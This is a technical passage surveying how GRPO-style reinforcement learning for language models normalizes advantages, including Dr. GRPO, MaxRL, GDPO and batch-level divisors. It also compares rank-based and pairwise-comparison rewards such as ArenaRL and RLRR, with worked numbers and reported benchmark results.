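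Dividing by a group's spread does not change the order of the responses within that group, so it mainly affects how much each group counts relative to the others in the batch.

### Extra weight for nearly unanimous groups

With pass/fail rewards, the spread depends only on the share of correct responses in the group, $\hat p$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, so the advantages are

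$$A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}.$$

If one response in eight is correct, dividing by the group's spread changes its advantage from +0.875 to +2.65, and the advantage of each wrong response from −0.125 to −0.38. If four of the eight are correct, the advantages change from ±0.5 to ±1. The division therefore roughly triples the advantages in the first group but only doubles them in the second.

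In very large groups, $\hat p$ equals the true pass rate $p$, and the division multiplies the prompt's gradient by

$$w(p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

This weight is 2 at a pass rate of 50%, 3.3 at 10% or 90%, and 7.1 at 2% or 98%. It favors very hard and very easy prompts equally. Because $w(p)$ is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, training maximizes the average of that function instead of the average pass rate.

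Liu, Chen and colleagues raised this objection in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and called the effect a question-level difficulty bias. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), omits the division by the standard deviation. They point out that rescaling advantages is common in reinforcement learning, but usually with one divisor for the whole batch, which does not change the balance between questions. Dr. GRPO also drops the division by response length, which had reduced the penalty per token for long wrong answers. Their 7-billion-parameter model reached 43.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition with both changes, so that result does not show how much removing the division by the standard deviation contributed.

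*What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the objection more strongly, claiming that nearly decided prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones. That is true of the one response that differs from the rest, but not of the group as a whole, because the division gives every group with both passes and failures the same root-mean-square advantage, exactly 1. Without the division, it is 0.5 for a group split four to four and 0.33 for a group split seven to one. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the standard deviation is exactly the size of the update. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, Dr. GRPO does not, and a third method, DAPO, discards the groups where it is zero.

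The bias is also weaker in small groups, because most groups on an extreme prompt are uniform and add nothing. To find the exact weight, note that the direction $s_i$ averages $\nabla p/p$ over correct responses and $-\nabla p/(1-p)$ over wrong ones. In each half of the group, the share of responses times the size of their advantage comes to $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$. Adding the two halves and averaging over groups gives

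$$w_G(p)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}\,\big]}{p(1-p)}.$$

With groups of eight, the weight is 1.86 at a pass rate of 50% and 2.57 at 2%, so the harder prompt counts 1.4 times as much. The ratio rises to about 3 with groups of 64, the size DeepSeekMath used, and would reach 3.6 in very large groups.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, found that dropping the division did not help on competition mathematics. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 10,000 problems, with eight responses per problem and a program that checked the answers. Averaged over four tests, the model solved 23.4% of problems per attempt with the division and 23.5% without it. In both cases, it solved 53.4% of problems at least once in 128 attempts. They explain that exact pass/fail rewards contain no noise for the division to amplify. The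 small group size is another reason to expect little difference.

### Noise in nearly tied groups

The division can do more harm when the rewards are continuous and noisy. Li and colleagues split the variance of a group's rewards into the variance of true quality, $\mathrm{Var}(f)$, and the variance of the noise, $\tau^2$:

$$\sigma_r^2\approx\mathrm{Var}(f)+\tau^2.$$

Dividing by $\sigma_r$ gives the advantages in every group a variance of 1, however much of it is noise.

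In the earlier example of a noisy judge, quality accounted for 94% of the variance in the scores of a varied group, but only 14% in a group of nearly equal responses. Dividing by each group's spread doesn't change these shares, because it scales quality and noise by the same factor. But when a batch combines the two groups, the division lowers quality's share of the combined variance from 89% to 54%, because both groups then contribute equally, whereas without it the varied group contributes most of the variance.

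To test this, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real users, with scores from a reward model. They used three rewards. One was the quality score alone, and the other two multiplied it by a measure of how much a response differed from the rest of its group, either in its word sequences or in its meaning. Each cell gives the result with the division, followed by the result without it:

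| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Arena-Hard creative writing win rate | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 / 52.6 | 61.1 / 68.1 | 2.08 / 2.28 |
| Quality × different wording | 48.5 / 53.8 | 65.3 / 71.9 | 2.79 / 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning | 51.6 / 55.2 | 69.7 / 68.8 | 3.35 / 5.49 |

Dropping the division improved eight of these nine results, and the one decline is well within its margin of error. The improvements in both quality and variety fit the noise explanation. But Li and colleagues trained only one model for each setting, and GPT-4o judged both win rates.

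Weng and colleagues report a similar pattern for a reward that combines rubric verdicts, an overall mark from a judge, and programmatic checks of explicit requirements. They replaced the division with a fixed multiplier:

$$A_i=6\,(r_i-\bar r).$$

The group with rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 now gets advantages of −3, 0 and +3, and the nearly tied group gets −0.3, 0 and +0.3. Multiplying by 6 is the same as dividing by a spread of 1/6 for every group. Groups with a wider spread than that get larger advantages than under GRPO, and groups with a narrower spread get smaller ones.

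Weng and colleagues compared the two methods on a 7-billion-parameter model. The training curves were similar at first, but the version with the fixed multiplier then improved faster and reached a higher peak, both in training reward and on a test of following instructions. This timing fits their observation that responses to the same prompt become closer in overall quality as training goes on. They present the experiment as a diagnostic, with smoothed curves and a different judge from the one in their main experiments. It supports the noise explanation, but less strongly than Li and colleagues' results on three rewards.

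### Why rescale at all

Without rescaling, the reward's units determine the size of the update. Skywork V1's scores for the Wimbledon question covered 18 points, while a rubric total like the one for the July question cannot vary by more than 1. If a batch mixed prompts with these two graders, the prompts scored by Skywork could produce updates many times larger, for reasons unrelated to quality. Dividing by each group's spread cancels the units and makes the updates comparable.

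Making training steps comparable in size across prompts also helps when small reward gaps reflect real differences in quality. If a precise grader scores three good proofs 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94 for concise writing, the division keeps those differences from having too little effect on training compared with the larger gaps on other prompts. Li and colleagues agree that the division helps when the rewards are reliable.

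Multiplying every advantage in a run by the same number, such as 10, has little lasting effect on the size of the updates, because Adam, the optimizer that Weng and colleagues used, divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of its gradient's size. It does weaken the penalty for moving away from the reference model relative to the advantages. But Adam cannot undo an imbalance between prompts, because it works only on the batch's combined gradient.

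In an experiment in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a model trained without the division failed to learn the required response format. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to use external tools, with four responses per question. The reward was the sum of a correctness score from −3 to 3 and a format score of 0 or 1. Before training, 4.7% of the model's test responses had the right format, and training raised this to 76.3% with the division but lowered it to zero without it. Average accuracy was similar, at 30.2% with the division and 29.3% without it. The results after training are averages over five runs, so a single unlucky run cannot explain the difference in format.

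The paper attributes the failure to unstable training. A more specific explanation, which the paper does not test, may be the different scales of the two scores. Responses that differ only in format are 1 point apart, while responses that differ in correctness can be 6 points apart. Without the division, groups whose responses differ only in format produce small updates, which are outweighed by larger updates from other groups. Dividing by the spread makes these groups count as much as any other.

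### One divisor for the whole batch

A compromise is to subtract each group's own average but divide every advantage by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r_{\text{group}}}{\mathrm{std}(\text{all rewards in the batch})}.$$

If the batch consists of the two groups from Weng and colleagues' example, the six rewards have a standard deviation of 0.29. The methods then compare as follows:

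| Scaling | Rewards 0, 0.5, 1 | Rewards 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.50, 0, +0.50 | −0.05, 0, +0.05 |
| Group's standard deviation | −1.22, 0, +1.22 | −1.22, 0, +1.22 |
| Fixed multiplier of 6 | −3.00, 0, +3.00 | −0.30, 0, +0.30 |
| Batch's standard deviation | −1.72, 0, +1.72 | −0.17, 0, +0.17 |

Only dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the tenfold difference between the gaps. The batch-level divisor keeps this difference and still cancels the units if every prompt has the same grader. It can't correct for scales that differ between prompts, as in the batch that uses Skywork V1 for some prompts and a rubric for others.

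A batch-level divisor can also become too small when nearly all responses in the batch get the same reward. If 98% of them pass, the batch's standard deviation is 0.14, and dividing by it multiplies every advantage by about 7. In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems of varying difficulty. On easy problems, the policy soon gave consistent answers, the spread of the rewards became very small, and dropping the division made training more stable and more effective. On hard problems, the spread stayed high and dropping the division made little difference. This experiment removed a batch-level divisor, so it is only indirect evidence about GRPO's own division, which can inflate the advantages in a single group even when rewards vary across the rest of the batch.

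Liu, Liu and colleagues also compared the group-level and batch-level divisors directly, subtracting the group average with both. The batch-level divisor did clearly better for both model sizes. They attribute this to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. When they combined it with a loss that counts every token equally, the combination outperformed GRPO and DAPO on average over six mathematics benchmarks.

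This finding is hard to reconcile with the mathematics result from Li and colleagues, who found that omitting the divisor made no difference. A batch-level divisor changes only the overall size of an update, so it should work much like having no divisor. The two comparisons used different training problems and starting models, and neither shows how much results vary across repeated runs. The evidence that a batch-level divisor beats GRPO's is therefore mixed for exact pass/fail rewards. The argument for a batch-level divisor is stronger for noisy continuous rewards, because it keeps nearly tied groups from counting as much as groups with large differences.

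### Dividing by the average reward

The choice of divisor can also follow from a choice of goal. Ordinary reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards raises the average pass rate. Maximum likelihood, the standard goal in supervised learning, would instead raise the average logarithm of the pass rate. Since

$$\nabla\log p=\frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p,$$

it gives each prompt a weight of $1/p$. Raising a pass rate from 1% to 2% then counts as much as raising another from 50% to 100%. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, approximate this goal with a method called MaxRL, which divides by the group's average reward:

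$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\bar r},$$

with no update if every response fails. When one response in eight is correct, it gets +7 and the wrong ones get −1. When seven are correct, they get +0.14 each and the wrong one still gets −1. GRPO would give that wrong response −2.65. MaxRL puts extra weight on hard prompts without doing the same for easy ones.

A finite group can only approximate the logarithm. Tajwar and colleagues expand it as

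$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

where $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail. Keeping only the first term gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and keeping all of them gives maximum likelihood. They prove that MaxRL with groups of $G$ responses follows the gradient of the first $G-1$ terms exactly. Differentiating those terms gives each prompt a weight of

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}{p}.$$

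Larger groups therefore bring the goal itself closer to maximum likelihood, in addition to making the updates less noisy. *RL2ML* (2026) develops further objectives between the two extremes that keep this exact match between the update and a stated goal. With groups of eight, the weights under the three choices of divisor are:

| Pass rate | No division | Standard deviation (GRPO) | Average reward (MaxRL) |
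|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.88 | 2.57 | 6.59 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 2.33 | 5.22 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 2.33 | 1.11 |
| 98% | 0.88 | 2.57 | 1.02 |

Tajwar and colleagues report that MaxRL outperformed GRPO and a leave-one-out baseline in every setting they tested. On mathematics, it was up to 20 times as efficient as GRPO at turning extra attempts into solved problems, assuming a perfect checker picks out the correct attempt. These results suggest that giving hard prompts extra weight can help, and that part of the problem with GRPO's weighting may be that it gives easy prompts the same extra weight.

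The same emphasis makes MaxRL sensitive to grading errors on hard prompts. If all eight responses in a group are wrong but the grader passes one, that response gets an advantage of +7, compared with +2.65 under GRPO and +0.875 without any division. The formula also doesn't work for rewards below zero. For the four failures with scores from −1.0 to −0.7, the average is −0.85, and dividing by it reverses the sign of every advantage, so the update would favor the worst answer.

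### Several rewards in one sum

Many training runs add up several rewards, for example for correctness, format and length. Liu, Dong and colleagues show that dividing by the spread of the sum can erase the difference between meeting one requirement and meeting two. They consider two responses and two pass/fail rewards, so that each response has a total of 0, 1 or 2:

| Totals of the two responses | GRPO advantages | Without the division |
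|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 |
| 0 and 2 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 |
| 1 and 2 | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 |

The paper gives ±0.71 instead of ±1 for GRPO because it uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$. With either formula, all three groups get the same advantages, even though the second response is better than the first in two respects in the middle row and in only one respect in the other rows.

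Their remedy, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), rescales each reward before adding them up:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Add the results for each response, with weights if some rewards matter more.
3. Rescale these sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

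Before the last step, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −1 and +1, while totals of 0 and 2 give −2 and +2. Skipping the division by the group's spread would also separate these two cases. Liu, Dong and colleagues object that in larger groups this produces only slightly more distinct sets of advantages than GRPO does. They also cite the tool-calling run in which the model never learned the format.

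In one of the paper's examples, GDPO gives no advantage when the rewards have equal weights, although the paper states that it would. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no advantage either. The second reward is one minus the first, so its rescaled values are the negatives of the first reward's and the two cancel. GDPO can separate equal totals when there are three or more rewards. Suppose two responses meet only the first of three criteria, a third response meets only the second, and a fourth meets only the third. GDPO gives the first two responses −0.15 each and the other two +0.15 each, because it gives more credit for a criterion that fewer responses meet. That is an improvement only if the rarer criteria are worth more.

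GDPO mostly did better than GRPO in the experiments. On tool use, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. The gains for a 3-billion-parameter model were smaller, at 1.7 and 0.6 points. In mathematics, three models received one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. GDPO had higher accuracy than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, lower accuracy in four and the same in one. It produced fewer overlong responses in all 15.

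GDPO's largest gain over GRPO was on AIME, where the smallest model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO nearly preserved its accuracy while cutting the share of responses over the length limit from 91.5% to 6.5%. In programming with three rewards, GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs on all four benchmarks.

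Rescaling each reward doesn't ensure that training prioritizes the rewards as intended. In the mathematics runs, both methods reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps, while correctness at first declined. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. Letting only correct responses earn the length reward worked better. Under GDPO, this change raised the model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% and its share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%.

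GDPO also applies GRPO's division to each reward, so it can amplify noise in a single criterion. Suppose four responses receive a pass/fail score for correctness and a judge's score for style:

| Correctness | Style | GRPO on the sum | GDPO before batch scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | +0.99 | −0.34 |
| 1 | 0.81 | +1.01 | +0.55 |
| 0 | 0.82 | −1.01 | −0.55 |
| 0 | 0.83 | −0.99 | +0.34 |

The style scores differ by at most 0.03, which could easily be judge noise. GRPO's advantages depend almost entirely on correctness, but GDPO makes one correct response less likely and one wrong response more likely. Liu, Dong and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this problem because programs could check all their rewards. Later, *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) used GDPO to train a search agent, and *APE* (2026) used it to train a model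 that improves prompts for generating images. In *APE*, a vision-language model scores the images on separate test points, so a small error on one point could have a large effect on the update.

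## Rewards based on rank among peers

Ordinary GRPO scores each answer separately and then subtracts the group's average, whereas a peer-relative reward is itself a comparison between answers. Subtracting the average removes the overall level of the group's scores from the update, but the trainer can still record that level or choose another baseline. If the grader returns only ranks, the trainer can't recover how good the group's answers were overall.

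### What ranks discard

Take a group of four excellent responses and a group of four poor ones. Their rubric scores lead to these advantages after GRPO's subtraction and division:

| Group | Rubric scores | Advantages from scores | Advantages from ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Poor | 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0 | +1.65, −0.11, −0.55, −0.99 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |

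GRPO removes the level and the overall spread of the scores in either case. But using ranks also removes the information that the first poor response is far ahead of the other three, and it changes the second poor response's advantage from slightly negative to clearly positive.

With rewards spaced evenly from 1 for the best response to 0 for the worst, every group of $N$ responses has the same average and the same standard deviation. GRPO's formula then reduces to

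$$A_i=\sqrt{\frac{3(N-1)}{N+1}}\left(1-\frac{2\,\mathrm{Rank}_i}{N-1}\right),$$

where the best response has rank 0. In any group of eight, the advantages run from +1.53 to −1.53 in equal steps of 0.44. The division by the spread does no further harm, since the divisor never changes, but the ranking has already given nearly tied groups the same weight as varied ones.

Recording only which answer won also discards the margin of the win. To evaluate stories, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) has a judge compare two texts on eight criteria and mark each win with one to five plus signs. The story with more plus signs wins, so a score of 20 to 19 counts as much as 35 to 3. The comparison prompt in *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) requires exactly one winner, so the judge must choose even between equally good research reports.

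If the grader only ranks responses within a group against each other, the average reward is always one half, however much the policy improves, so the trainer has to measure progress separately. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to periodically sample responses to a fixed set of prompts and estimate Elo ratings (the rating system used in chess) from pairwise comparisons.

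A constant average may seem to leave nothing to optimize. Write $P(y\succ y')$ for the probability that the judge prefers $y$ to $y'$, and $w(y)$ for the average of this probability over the policy's own responses $y'$. Every match has one winner, so for any policy

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,w(y)=\tfrac12.$$

The update is still not zero, because the policy gradient holds the opponents fixed. It makes responses with $w(y)$ above one half more likely and the others less likely. Training therefore favors responses that beat the current policy, and this standard changes as the policy does.

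### ArenaRL and the compression of scores

*ArenaRL*, a method from Tongyi Lab at Alibaba, trains language-model agents to work through tasks in many steps with tools such as web search. Its tasks include trip planning and research reports, which have no single right answer. As the agent improves, its responses become alike and their scores crowd into a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9, where noise in the judge's scoring hides the real differences. The ArenaRL team calls this discriminative collapse.

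To illustrate the noise in the judge's scores, the team scored the responses to one query many times. Repeated scores of the same response varied about as much as scores of different responses within a single round. The variation within a round already includes the judge's noise, so the real differences between responses must have been smaller than the scores suggested.

Ranks enlarge the noise in scores for close responses, as GRPO's division by the spread does, because the best of eight responses gets +1.53 whether it was clearly better or ranked first by luck. ArenaRL's remedy therefore depends on the judge ordering close responses more accurately when it compares them side by side.

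In each match, ArenaRL's judge reads two complete attempts, including the reasoning and the tool calls, and scores both against a rubric. It then repeats the evaluation with the order reversed, because language models often favor whichever response comes first or second. The attempt with the higher total wins. The team tried five ways of arranging the matches:

- **Round-robin:** every response meets every other, and the share of wins determines the rank.
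- **Anchor-based:** every response meets one "anchor", which the current policy writes by always choosing the most probable next token. The scores from these matches determine the rank.
- **Seeded single-elimination:** the anchor matches provide a first ranking, and a knockout tournament then pairs the strongest seed with the weakest, and so on.
- **Double-elimination:** a response drops out after two defeats, with a random initial draw.
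- **Swiss-system:** in each round, responses with the same record meet, and nobody drops out.

Seeding keeps the best responses from meeting too early. If the four July responses enter a knockout in a random draw, A meets B in the first round with probability one third, and B, the second-best response, is eliminated in the same round as C or D. With correct seeds, A meets D and B meets C, so A and B can only meet in the final. C and D are both eliminated in the first round, and their average scores decide which ranks higher.

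The team trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each design, using groups of eight, and tested each one on 250 travel requests. The win rate is the share of decided comparisons in which two judges preferred the trained model's response to a strong commercial model's.

| Design | Matches, 8 responses | Matches, 16 responses | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | – | 16.4% |
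| Anchor-based | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |
| Swiss-system | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
| Double-elimination | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single-elimination | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| Round-robin | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |

The team chose the seeded knockout, which scored within half a point of the round-robin with half the matches. In a group of four it would save no matches, since both designs need six. With 250 requests, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of roughly 3 points, so the table is better evidence of the gain over no reinforcement learning than of the order of the five designs.

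### ArenaRL against GRPO with scores

For the main comparison, the team trained the same starting model with GRPO and with a variant called Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), using rewards from responses scored individually. ArenaRL used groups of 16 responses for travel and writing and groups of 8 for research.

| Training | Travel, win rate | Research, win rate | Research, valid answers | Writing, average score |
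|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% | 72.2 |
| GRPO with scores | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% | 73.6 |
| GSPO with scores | 17.2% | 25.2% | 21% | 73.0 |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% | 80.3 |

The win rates on research tasks cover only valid answers, because many runs filled the model's context window before producing one. If each missing answer counted as a loss, ArenaRL would win about 64 of 100 comparisons and GRPO about four.

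These gaps are too large to be chance, but they don't isolate the effect of ranking. The judge for the score-based runs used the same rubric as ArenaRL's judge but received only the final answer, while ArenaRL's judge also received the reasoning and tool calls. The score-based judge therefore couldn't penalize an agent for filling its context window with searches, which may be one reason GRPO produced fewer valid answers than the untrained starting point.

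ArenaRL's travel win rate rose with group size, from 20.8% with groups of two to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16.

Qwen3-Max was the judge during training and one of the two judges for the travel and research tests, so those tests could favor a policy that had adapted to its preferences. The team found that the automatic verdicts matched human ones 73.9% of the time. Though incomplete, this agreement makes it unlikely that the whole gain comes from adapting to one judge.

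### Rank combined with correctness

Where a program can check the answer, ranks can supplement its verdict instead of replacing it. Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, call their version Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR). It processes a group of eight responses in four steps:

1. A program marks each response right (1) or wrong (0).
2. A ranking model reads four responses at a time and predicts their order.
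3. A sorting rule puts right answers above wrong ones, then shorter right answers above longer ones in bands of 2,048 tokens. The ranking model's order decides the rest.
4. Each response receives its verdict plus a small bonus for rank.

The ranking model is a 7-billion-parameter language model that ranks responses without first scoring each one. In its 25,000 training examples, right answers always ranked above wrong ones. Scores from an existing reward model decided the order among equally correct responses. When a wrong answer scored higher than a right one, the team discarded the scores and used a stronger language model's ranking.

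The reward for a response with verdict $s_i$ and rank $r_i$ is

$$R_i=s_i+0.1\tanh\!\left(\frac{r_{\max}}{r_i}-1\right),$$

where the best response has rank 1 and the worst has rank $r_{\max}$. The bonus never exceeds 0.1, so a wrong answer cannot overtake a right one. Niu and colleagues chose the hyperbolic tangent to give top responses a strong boost, but in a group of eight the first response gets only 0.0005 more than the second. The largest gap is between the fourth and the fifth.

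A final step limits advantages that contradict the verdict. A right answer's advantage cannot fall below −0.001, and a wrong answer's cannot rise above +0.001. With eight distinct ranks, this limit never applies in a group with both right and wrong answers, because the verdict outweighs the bonus. In a uniform group it changes half of the advantages:

| Rank | Bonus | Advantage before the limit | All eight right | All eight wrong |
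|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | +1.12 | +1.12 | +0.001 |
| 2 | 0.100 | +1.10 | +1.10 | +0.001 |
| 3 | 0.093 | +0.93 | +0.93 | +0.001 |
| 4 | 0.076 | +0.47 | +0.47 | +0.001 |
| 5 | 0.054 | −0.13 | −0.001 | −0.13 |
| 6 | 0.032 | −0.71 | −0.001 | −0.71 |
| 7 | 0.014 | −1.20 | −0.001 | −1.20 |
| 8 | 0.000 | −1.58 | −0.001 | −1.58 |

RLRR reinforces the better half of the answers when every answer in a group is correct, and suppresses the worse half when every answer is wrong. The advantages in these groups no longer sum to zero, so RLRR restores some of the information about absolute quality that a ranking discards.

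Niu and colleagues also tested a version whose reward depends only on rank, with evenly spaced values as in ArenaRL, so the verdict affects the reward only by affecting the order. The table compares both versions with GRPO and with DAPO, which discards uniform groups. It gives average accuracy on eight mathematics and two logic benchmarks, and average tokens per response.

| Training | 1.5B: mathematics | 1.5B: logic | 1.5B: tokens | 8B: mathematics | 8B: logic | 8B: tokens |
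|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.4 | 12.5 | 6,943 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 6,567 |
| DAPO | 54.0 | 17.6 | 9,536 | 64.2 | 63.3 | 5,871 |
| Verdict plus rank | 55.4 | 24.8 | 6,484 | 65.9 | 64.8 | 5,025 |
| Rank alone | 55.5 | 18.8 | 6,727 | 64.1 | 61.9 | 5,287 |

Adding rank to the verdict gave the best or nearly the best accuracy throughout, and the shortest responses. But the lead in accuracy depends on group size. In a separate experiment with the smaller model, RLRR beat GRPO by 1.0 point with groups of eight and tied it at 55.4 with groups of 16. In larger groups, the answers are less likely to all get the same verdict, so the ranking has fewer ties to break.

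Another test casts doubt on how much the ranking itself contributes. Niu and colleagues kept right answers above wrong ones but ordered equally correct responses at random. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 36.3 with GRPO, 37.5 with the random order and 38.0 with the ranking model, so random order achieved 1.2 of the ranking model's 1.7-point gain. They attribute this to placing right answers above wrong ones, but GRPO's pass/fail reward already does that. The limit on advantages may be a better explanation, though the experiment does not separate the two. If the random-order run kept that limit, it still reinforced some responses in all-right groups and suppressed some in all-wrong groups, while both kinds of group give GRPO no learning signal.

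### The same scores, turned into ranks

Niu and colleagues ran a cleaner test of ranks against scores by keeping the same reward model and changing only whether its scores were converted to ranks. They used writing tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and two reward models. Converting scores to ranks raised the overall WritingBench result from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with the other. Their own ranking model reached 81.3, but it also had different training data, so that larger gain is not evidence for ranks themselves.

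*GOPO* (2026) makes the same substitution for summaries and chat. The method reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half the training steps, but at that point a judge preferred its responses to GRPO's only slightly more than half the time. This suggests that the method speeds up learning more than it improves the final policy.

Converting scores to ranks adds no information, so any benefit must come from how it changes the gaps between them. In a group of eight, GRPO can give a single outlier an advantage of up to +2.65, which leaves each of the others near −0.38 even if their scores differ. Using ranks caps the best response's advantage at +1.53 and spreads the others out.

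Spreading out close scores helps only if their order is right. In the Wimbledon example, Skywork V1 scored Sock, the wrong answer, half a point above Farah, a correct one, with Djokovic far ahead of both. GRPO's advantages for Djokovic, Sock and Farah would be +1.41, −0.68 and −0.74, so Sock would lead Farah by only 0.06. Using ranks instead changes the advantages to +1.22, 0 and −1.22, which keeps the wrong order and makes Sock's lead over Farah 20 times as large.

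### When comparisons are more reliable

The case for rank-based rewards is stronger when the grader compares responses directly. A judge that scores responses one at a time may be lenient in one call and strict in the next, and that difference ends up in the scores. When it compares two responses in the same call, the same leniency applies to both and does not affect their ranking.

Suppose the judge's leniency varies between calls with a standard deviation of 0.05, and its remaining error on each response has a standard deviation of 0.02. If one response is truly better by 0.03, scoring the two separately puts them in the right order 65% of the time, while comparing them in one call does so 86% of the time. For a true difference of 0.3, both methods are almost always right, so comparisons help most when responses are close in quality. If the judge's errors come mainly from misreading one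 of the responses, seeing the other does not help.

StepFun found that people judged research reports more reliably side by side, which fits this argument. *RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from training with generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgment of which of two responses is better. In one condition, the reward model compared each response with a single response from the current policy, and the reward was the probability that the reward model gave to its preference. In another, it compared the group's responses with one another, and each response's reward was its number of wins.

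With the same 3-billion-parameter judge, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 31.4% when the rewards were the judge's probabilities and 36.4% when they were win counts. With a reward model that assigned ordinary scores and was trained on the same preference labels, the win rate was 30.5%. Part of the gain may come from the number of opponents. When a judge reasons before its verdict, its probabilities tend to be close to 0 or 1, so a single opponent gives little more than a pass or a fail, while seven opponents give up to eight reward levels.

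Win counts can also reflect how much better one response is than another, as Wang and colleagues say they do, but only when the judge is unsure. A clearly better response then wins more reliably than a slightly better one. If the judge is consistent, the best of eight responses wins seven matches, the next wins six, and so on, whatever the margins.

Ranks also make it easier to combine judges. In *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), several judges rank the whole group, with ties allowed, and the trainer averages their ranks. A strict judge and a lenient one can then count equally without using the same scale. If every response breaks a hard rule that a program can check, the trainer skips the ranking so that no response earns a reward just for breaking the rule less badly than the others.

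When a reliable checker exists, comparisons may be most useful for groups of answers that all receive the same verdict. *Reasoning Arena* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the pass/fail reward for groups with both right and wrong answers, and uses a judge to compare the reasoning, pair by pair, only when the answers are all right or all wrong. On average, its 8-billion-parameter policy did 7.6% better than pass/fail training on competition mathematics and programming, and training was 27% to 41% faster. This design limits the damage from a poor judge, since the judge's preferences never conflict with the checker's verdicts within a group.

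A judge's accuracy on a fixed test may not carry over to training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* distinguishes a judge's agreement on pairs of human-written stories from its agreement on pairs that the policy writes as it changes during training. As training makes the responses more alike, the pairs become harder to judge, just when the case for comparisons depends most on the judge's accuracy.

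### Judge calls and contradictory preferences

Comparisons need more calls to the judge than scores do, and each call covers two responses instead of one. The table counts the calls for one prompt:

| Method | 8 responses | 16 responses |
|---|---|---|
| One score per response | 8 | 16 |
| All pairs, one order | 28 | 120 |
| All pairs, both orders | 56 | 240 |
| ArenaRL's seeded knockout, both orders | 28 | 60 |
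| Reasoning Arena, three opponents | 18 | 42 |
| Eight fixed reference answers | 64 | 128 |
| Eight fixed reference answers, eight votes | 512 | 1,024 |

Zhou and colleagues save calls by starting the comparisons before the group is complete. Each new response meets only the best, the worst and the median of those that have already arrived. They also show each pair in just one order, chosen at random, which turns a bias toward the first position into random noise. A response with three strong opponents would lose more often than an equal one with weak opponents, so they don't use raw win rates. They estimate a strength $\beta_i$ for each response from the Bradley–Terry model, in which response $i$ beats response $j$ with probability

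$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

The strengths are then rescaled so that the best response in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which again removes information about how good the group is overall and how far apart its best and worst responses are.

RLRR's ranking model avoids most of this extra computation because it orders four responses in a single pass. Niu and colleagues estimate that 100 training steps take 79.1 GPU hours with this model, compared with 72.8 with a program that checks answers and 85.5 with a reward model that scores each response separately.

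Judges also give inconsistent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In a group of these three, each response wins once, so all three get the same reward and an advantage of zero. Over longer training, such a cycle can keep changing which kind of response earns the most reward. If the policy mostly writes responses like A, those like C win most of their matches and become more common. Responses like B then do the same, followed by responses like A again.

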